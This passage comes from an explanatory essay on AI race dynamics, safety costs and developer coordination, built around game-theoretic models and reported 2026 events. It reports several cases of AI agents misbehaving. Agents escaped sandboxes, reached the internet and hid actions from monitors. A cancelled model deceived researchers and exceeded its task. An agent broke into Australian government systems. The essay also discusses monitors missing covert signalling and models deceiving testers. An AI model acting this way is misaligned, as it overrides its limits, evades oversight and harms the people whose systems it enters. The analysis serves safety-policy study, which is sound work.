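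The delay also helped OpenAI find security weaknesses. The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how it moved its training and testing into an offline environment and had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The agents found ways to escape restricted environments and reach the internet, and to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI said that it had fixed the weaknesses, and that none of them gave agents a trivial way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

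Outsiders haven't confirmed all of OpenAI's repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a trial review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

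OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had expected it to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*). But in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Live Science that it had failed the company's requirements for staying within a task, getting permission and communicating with the user (UA.News, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*).

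OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If this model replaced the cancelled one, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than OpenAI had planned, a delay equivalent to a factor of 1.1 to 1.3 at the four-month rate. The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that developers pay 20% less to use the new model than they did for GPT-6 Astra. If safety measures had added 10% to the new price, it would still have been 12% lower than the old one. A leader whose costs are falling this quickly could probably absorb such an added expense for a while, unless its rivals cut their prices too.

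These decisions are good evidence that competition doesn't always force developers to ignore a failure. But the companies had seen the failures, some of which were already public, and the delays lasted days or weeks. We can't infer from them whether a company would accept a year's delay, or any delay for a failure its tests didn't reveal.

### When better oversight pays for itself

The cancelled model was also a bad product. Few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. If this is typical, developers will pay for a good deal of safety without anyone forcing them to.

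The tax may even be negative. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with human feedback, to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples to follow. The smaller model won because the original GPT-3 hadn't been trained to follow instructions. This comparison doesn't count what customers lose when a model refuses a legitimate request. In the MONA experiments, the model with stricter oversight also wrote better programs, even though it scored lower on the tests it wrote itself.

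Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give a mathematical argument that competition can help. They imagine a doctor who can consult several medical AIs, each made by a different drug company. Every AI wants good treatment but also favours its maker's drugs. None of them shares the doctor's aims exactly, but the average of their aims does, because the biases cancel out. More generally, the argument requires that some weighted mixture of the AIs' aims comes close to the user's:

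|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

Here U₁ to Uₖ measure how much each AI values an outcome, and u measures how much the user values it. The weights w are not negative, c is a constant and ε is a small error. The condition must hold for every action and every state of the world.

In one version, the user tests all the AIs to work out how well she would do with each, then uses only the best. Collina and colleagues prove that she does almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI once no provider can gain by changing its AI. A provider that let its AI push the company's drugs too hard would lose her to a competitor.

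This is a strong reason to expect competition to remove faults that buyers can see. But it assumes that the user can tell how well each AI serves her. Where she can't, she would reward whichever AI seemed best. It also assumes that the AIs' biases cancel out. If all the developers trained their AIs on ratings from people who trust a confident tone, every AI may have learned the same bias, and combining the AIs would not remove it.

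High scores for alignment may also partly reflect ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models' general ability with their scores on tests used to measure alignment with human preferences. The correlation was 0.79 for one test and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. The average correlation between ability tests was 0.68, so these alignment tests were about as closely related to ability as ability tests were to one another. A company can therefore raise its alignment scores by making its models more capable, without making them safer. The finding covers older models and doesn't prove that training on preferences has no safety benefit, but it weakens the inference that a popular model is safe.

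In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) agree that companies already have strong reasons to do alignment work that makes AI more useful. They worry that this work could stop too early, in what they call a dangerous valley, where an AI is safe enough for the company to release but not safe enough for society.

For example, suppose releasing an AI is worth 10 to the company and nothing to anyone else. An accident would cost the company 50 and other people 950. The company gains from a release if the chance of an accident is below 20%, because its own expected loss is then less than 10. Society gains only if the chance is below 1%. If alignment work reduces the chance from 30% to 5%, the company releases an AI it would have held back, and society takes on an expected loss of 50 for a benefit of 10.

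Customers won't necessarily punish a company for harm to others. Hugging Face, for example, was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the attack. UA.News reports that on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research Australian health spending got into a government statistics service, then into three more government systems when it met obstacles. Australian authorities complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell them. The company has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Better oversight might have prevented some of this, but much of the benefit would have gone to people who weren't paying for it.

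A developer with a large enough lead can take time for safety work even when customers won't pay for it. With a 12-month lead, it could spend three months on better oversight and still be nine months ahead, a factor of almost 5 at the four-month doubling rate. With a two-month lead, the same work would put it behind. This is why Hubinger defines training competitiveness by whether a team keeps some of its lead.

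Leike thinks a large performance tax is also tolerable when AI does alignment research, because the AI doesn't have to compete for customers. Suppose that, without a tax, the alignment research for each new generation would cost 1% as much as developing the new system. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer could still afford. If researchers had to find a lasting solution only once, even a hundredfold cost might be acceptable.

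However, Leike warned that these taxes can compound if each generation is taxed more heavily than the last. If the cost of the research rose elevenfold again, from 11% to 121%, the research would cost more than the system it was meant to align. Delay would also still matter, because if alignment research couldn't keep up with AI's abilities, Leike expected people would have to slow or pause AI progress, which he called a very difficult coordination problem.

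## What coordination among developers can change

As Christiano argued, no developer can safely adopt an uncompetitive safety method alone. But the more a method reduces competitiveness, the more each developer gains by dropping it while the others keep it, so agreement is hardest to reach on the methods that most need it.

### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

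A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, none of them knows anyone's capability, and one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now slightly more likely, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

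s = µ ÷ (en)

or at complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1, using this formula and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
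| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and extra teams usually do. Extra teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With the importance of capability set at µ = 10 and enmity at e = 1, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

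Teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, but this may not count against having developers inspect one another, because the modeled teams have no agreement to enforce. A team that could see its rivals taking precautions might be more willing to take its own. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and making agreements, and they acknowledge that secrecy can hinder both.

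The model also quantifies Christiano's point. In the model, a developer gives up one unit of capability to be completely safe. If a better oversight method halved that loss, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. For two bitter rivals who know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 42% without any agreement between them.

### When each side would hold back if the other did

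People often justify racing to build powerful AI by saying that they would like to stop, but if they did, somebody worse would build it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that this argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. In an assurance game, by contrast, each player prefers restraint if the other shows it too.

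*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, works out which of these games two countries would be playing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. In the model, each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the extra risk of catastrophe.

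Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected prize by

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If g is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3, so that g is 16. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| What happens | Catastrophe costs 10 | Catastrophe costs 30 |
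|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 34 | 14 |

When the cost is 30, a country does best to hold back if its rival does and to accelerate if its rival accelerates. Its best choice therefore depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. With these payoffs, restraint is worth it when that probability is above g ÷ c, or 53% in this case. When the cost is 10, g ÷ c is 1.6, so no probability is high enough. But if a cheaper safety method raised x to 0.45, g would fall to 4, and a country facing a cost of 10 would need to be only 40% confident that its rival would hold back.

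*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies similar reasoning to companies. It lists five conditions that help them cooperate: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a large shared loss if everyone defects, little to lose by cooperating when others don't, and little to gain by exploiting others who cooperate. It also warns that being first may be worth less than people assume, since later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. That would make A − B smaller and cooperation easier.

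A developer bases its decision on its own estimate of c. If its overseers have missed a deceptive failure, it may put c at 10 when the true figure is 30, and conclude that it has no choice but to race. Better oversight can therefore make an agreement possible by showing the parties how much they have to fear.

### Whether racing makes sense once it has begun

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. He considers two rivals who are already racing and must decide when to deploy. If either deploys an AI that ruins everybody, both suffer equally, so the harm cancels out of the decision and leaves only the prize for being first. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", where rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

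The RAND example shows the same effect. If its rival accelerates, a country gains 16 by accelerating too, whether the loss from a catastrophe is 10 or 30. The two analyses therefore lead to the same conclusion about how to treat a rival who is certain to race. But Abraham and colleagues start before either side has chosen, when a rival might still hold back, while Tan starts after both have begun racing.

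Tan's conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that the loser gets almost nothing and that waiting does not make ruin less likely. If two hurried deployments are more dangerous than one, a developer gains some safety by waiting even when its rival doesn't. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, though the short pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are weak evidence against this.

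Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest. To represent the usual case for racing, they give a country a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of risks such as nuclear war and loss of control. The countries are still in a prisoner's dilemma, since a country whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

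Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore depends on two further claims. The first is that the winner of a race may not be able to dominate the loser, who could steal the leading model or be only slightly behind. The second is that a country's own restraint can make its rival more likely to hold back. They are unsure what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They also mention that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, the payoff for a mutual race would fall below 0, and a country should hold back even if its rival races.

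*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the assumptions that motivate a race. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race makes both war between great powers and loss of control more likely. They call this a trust dilemma and consider cooperation the better strategy.

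Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this assumes both that China would not attack before losing and that the American government would use the lead for safety. They also see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could start one. Public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme, but a country that treats its rival as certain to race gives up the chance to find out whether the rival would have raced anyway.

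### What an agreement has to supply

The parties need a common limit that they can measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Computing power is easier to count, but algorithms keep improving. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a system that took 100 units today would take 12.5 in three years. A fixed limit of 50 would stop that system for only a year, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit.

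They also need ways to check on one another. In a repeated version of the RAND model, countries choose a pace each round, and AGI doesn't arrive in that round with probability p. If they stick to their choices, both will hold back as long as

(g − c) × (1 − p) ÷ p < C − F

where C is what a country earns per round while both hold back and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With g = 16 and c = 10, cautious development has to earn only about 0.3 more per round if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving, but 6 more if the chance is 50%. Abraham and colleagues keep this chance constant, but the comparison suggests that an agreement which holds while AGI seems distant could break down as it gets close.

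A threat to retaliate can make restraint more stable, but only if each side can detect cheating. Tan thinks verification would slow the race during development but could make the last stage unstable, because one party might abandon restraint and finish alone. He proposes agreeing in advance to share the gains, so that coming second is less disastrous.

Tan's other remedy is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. In his two-player game, the liability has to reach twice the loss each player suffers, because each would otherwise ignore the other's loss. He concedes that nobody could enforce this after an existential disaster, but thinks the prospect would still deter developers beforehand. That deterrent effect seems doubtful for the largest harms. A company with assets of $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so raising its liability from $2 trillion to $200 trillion wouldn't deter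 it any further.

An agreement must also cover developers who are behind, or they will catch up. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Better algorithms will eventually let people build powerful systems on ordinary hardware, so even a limit that covers every large data centre may not last.

Companies that agree to delay products may break competition law, even if their intentions are good, because the law generally forbids rivals from restricting output together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for a ban on competitive bidding. Governments can avoid this problem by setting limits themselves or exempting such agreements.

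Sharing safety research is much easier. No country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI, so even rivals have reason to help each other prevent it. The United States had a similar reason during the Cold War to tell the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think this kind of cooperation could succeed even if other kinds fail. It wouldn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, but it would make safety easier for everyone to achieve.

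### How much oversight work the extra time allows

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorted scenarios by how much political will there is to address the risk.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | Around ten years |
| B | The US government, which protects its companies' lead | One to three years |
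| C | The leading company, which spends much of its lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small group of staff at a company that mostly isn't willing | Almost none |

Plan C allows at most nine months for alignment. OpenAI spent that long aligning GPT-3, and people could still judge most of that model's work. Under Plan D, staff would mainly have to use measures that cause no delay, such as running a monitor on the model's reasoning without training against it. Plans A and B leave time to test whether a method such as debate still works when the model engages in exploration hacking, and to replace the method if it doesn't.

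Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that the ability to stop is important because much safety research consists of tests that show whether a system is too dangerous to develop further or release. A developer that has too much to lose by stopping gains little from a bad result. Pace also matters, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

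Supporters of racing argue that alignment research needs capable systems, both as subjects and as research assistants. If they are right, ten years with today's models might be worth less than two years with better ones. But this is mainly an argument about when to slow down. Developers would want most of the extra time when their systems are good enough to help with the research but still too weak to defeat their overseers, and they can't slow down then if competition sets the pace.

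### What developers and governments agreed to in 2026

The companies' safety policies account for less careful rivals. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first confirmed that the risks had changed and announced the decision. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

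Such clauses make sense in an assurance game, where nobody should hold back alone. But they only let a careful developer lower its standards towards a careless competitor's, and don't require the competitor to do anything. These policies can delay a company's own models, but the company can rewrite them, as Anthropic did.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. The evaluators could help verify an agreement, but the promises are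 voluntary and set no limit on capability.

Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration and other critics of regulation cite the danger of falling behind competitors. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord's main provisions as internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force and doesn't limit how capable a system may be.

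Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue about superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither the channel nor the dialogue restricts development. Talks like these can raise each side's confidence that the other might hold back, and cooperation in an assurance game depends on that confidence, but they don't give either side a way to check whether the other is holding back.

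The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers, although an amendment in July postponed those for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027. Both laws can force developers to spend more on safety, which spreads part of the cost across competitors, but neither limits how capable a model can be. The agreements of 2026 therefore provide some means of verification but contain almost no commitments that could be verified.

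### What coordination would cost

An agreement could entrench the companies that are already ahead. Fewer teams are safer in the race model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. But the leaders would probably help to write the tests, and a rule that slows everybody equally keeps challengers behind. Customers would have fewer companies to switch to when an assistant served them badly. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country with a monopoly on superintelligence could itself become a dictatorship.

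Delay would also postpone the benefits of aligned AI, which might cure diseases and make people much richer. Suppose these benefits would be equally large in each of the next 100 years. A year's delay then loses about 1% of them, and is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. This calculation leaves out the people who would die during that year but could have been saved by the AI, so someone who gives them more weight should demand a larger reduction in risk.

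Agreements may also fail or leave out an important developer. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make itself more resilient and prepare to counter hostile uses of AI, rather than race or restrict the pace of progress. These preparations are useful whether or not anyone signs a treaty, but they help much less if a developer's own AI is working against the developer.

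### Failures that need no rival

In the race model, a single team with no competitors would choose complete safety, so no disaster could follow. This holds only because the team knows exactly how safe its AI is. A real developer with faulty oversight might spend years on precautions, see excellent test results, and still deploy a system that had learned to behave deceptively during testing. An inspector who relied on the monitor in the loan experiment would have certified a model that was secretly signalling nationality, and using the same monitor after a ten-year pause would have given the same result.

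A common standard could make oversight failures worse. If an agreement lets developers proceed once their systems reach a certain score, they all have a reason to train for that score, and a flaw in the test becomes a flaw in every system. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of using AI is falling much faster than people's ability to check its work is improving, which makes it profitable to deploy unchecked systems. An agreement can reduce the temptation to skip checks by making every developer pay for them. But Catalini and colleagues also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two can share blind spots. Competitors that agreed to use the same AI monitor could all miss the same deception.

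A survey of 272 experts fits this distinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked them about the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts put the chance at 16.6% for competition between developers and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, which include deception. They estimated that practical countermeasures would reduce the risk from competition to below 10% but leave the risk from dangerous capabilities above 10%. The exact figures mean little because they are opinions about overlapping categories.

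Coordination helps most with a failure that somebody has already noticed, because the developer can then stop and fix it without falling behind competitors. For an undetected failure, the extra time it provides is useful only if developers spend it looking for what their overseers miss, for example by deliberately training models to deceive the overseers and checking whether the overseers notice.
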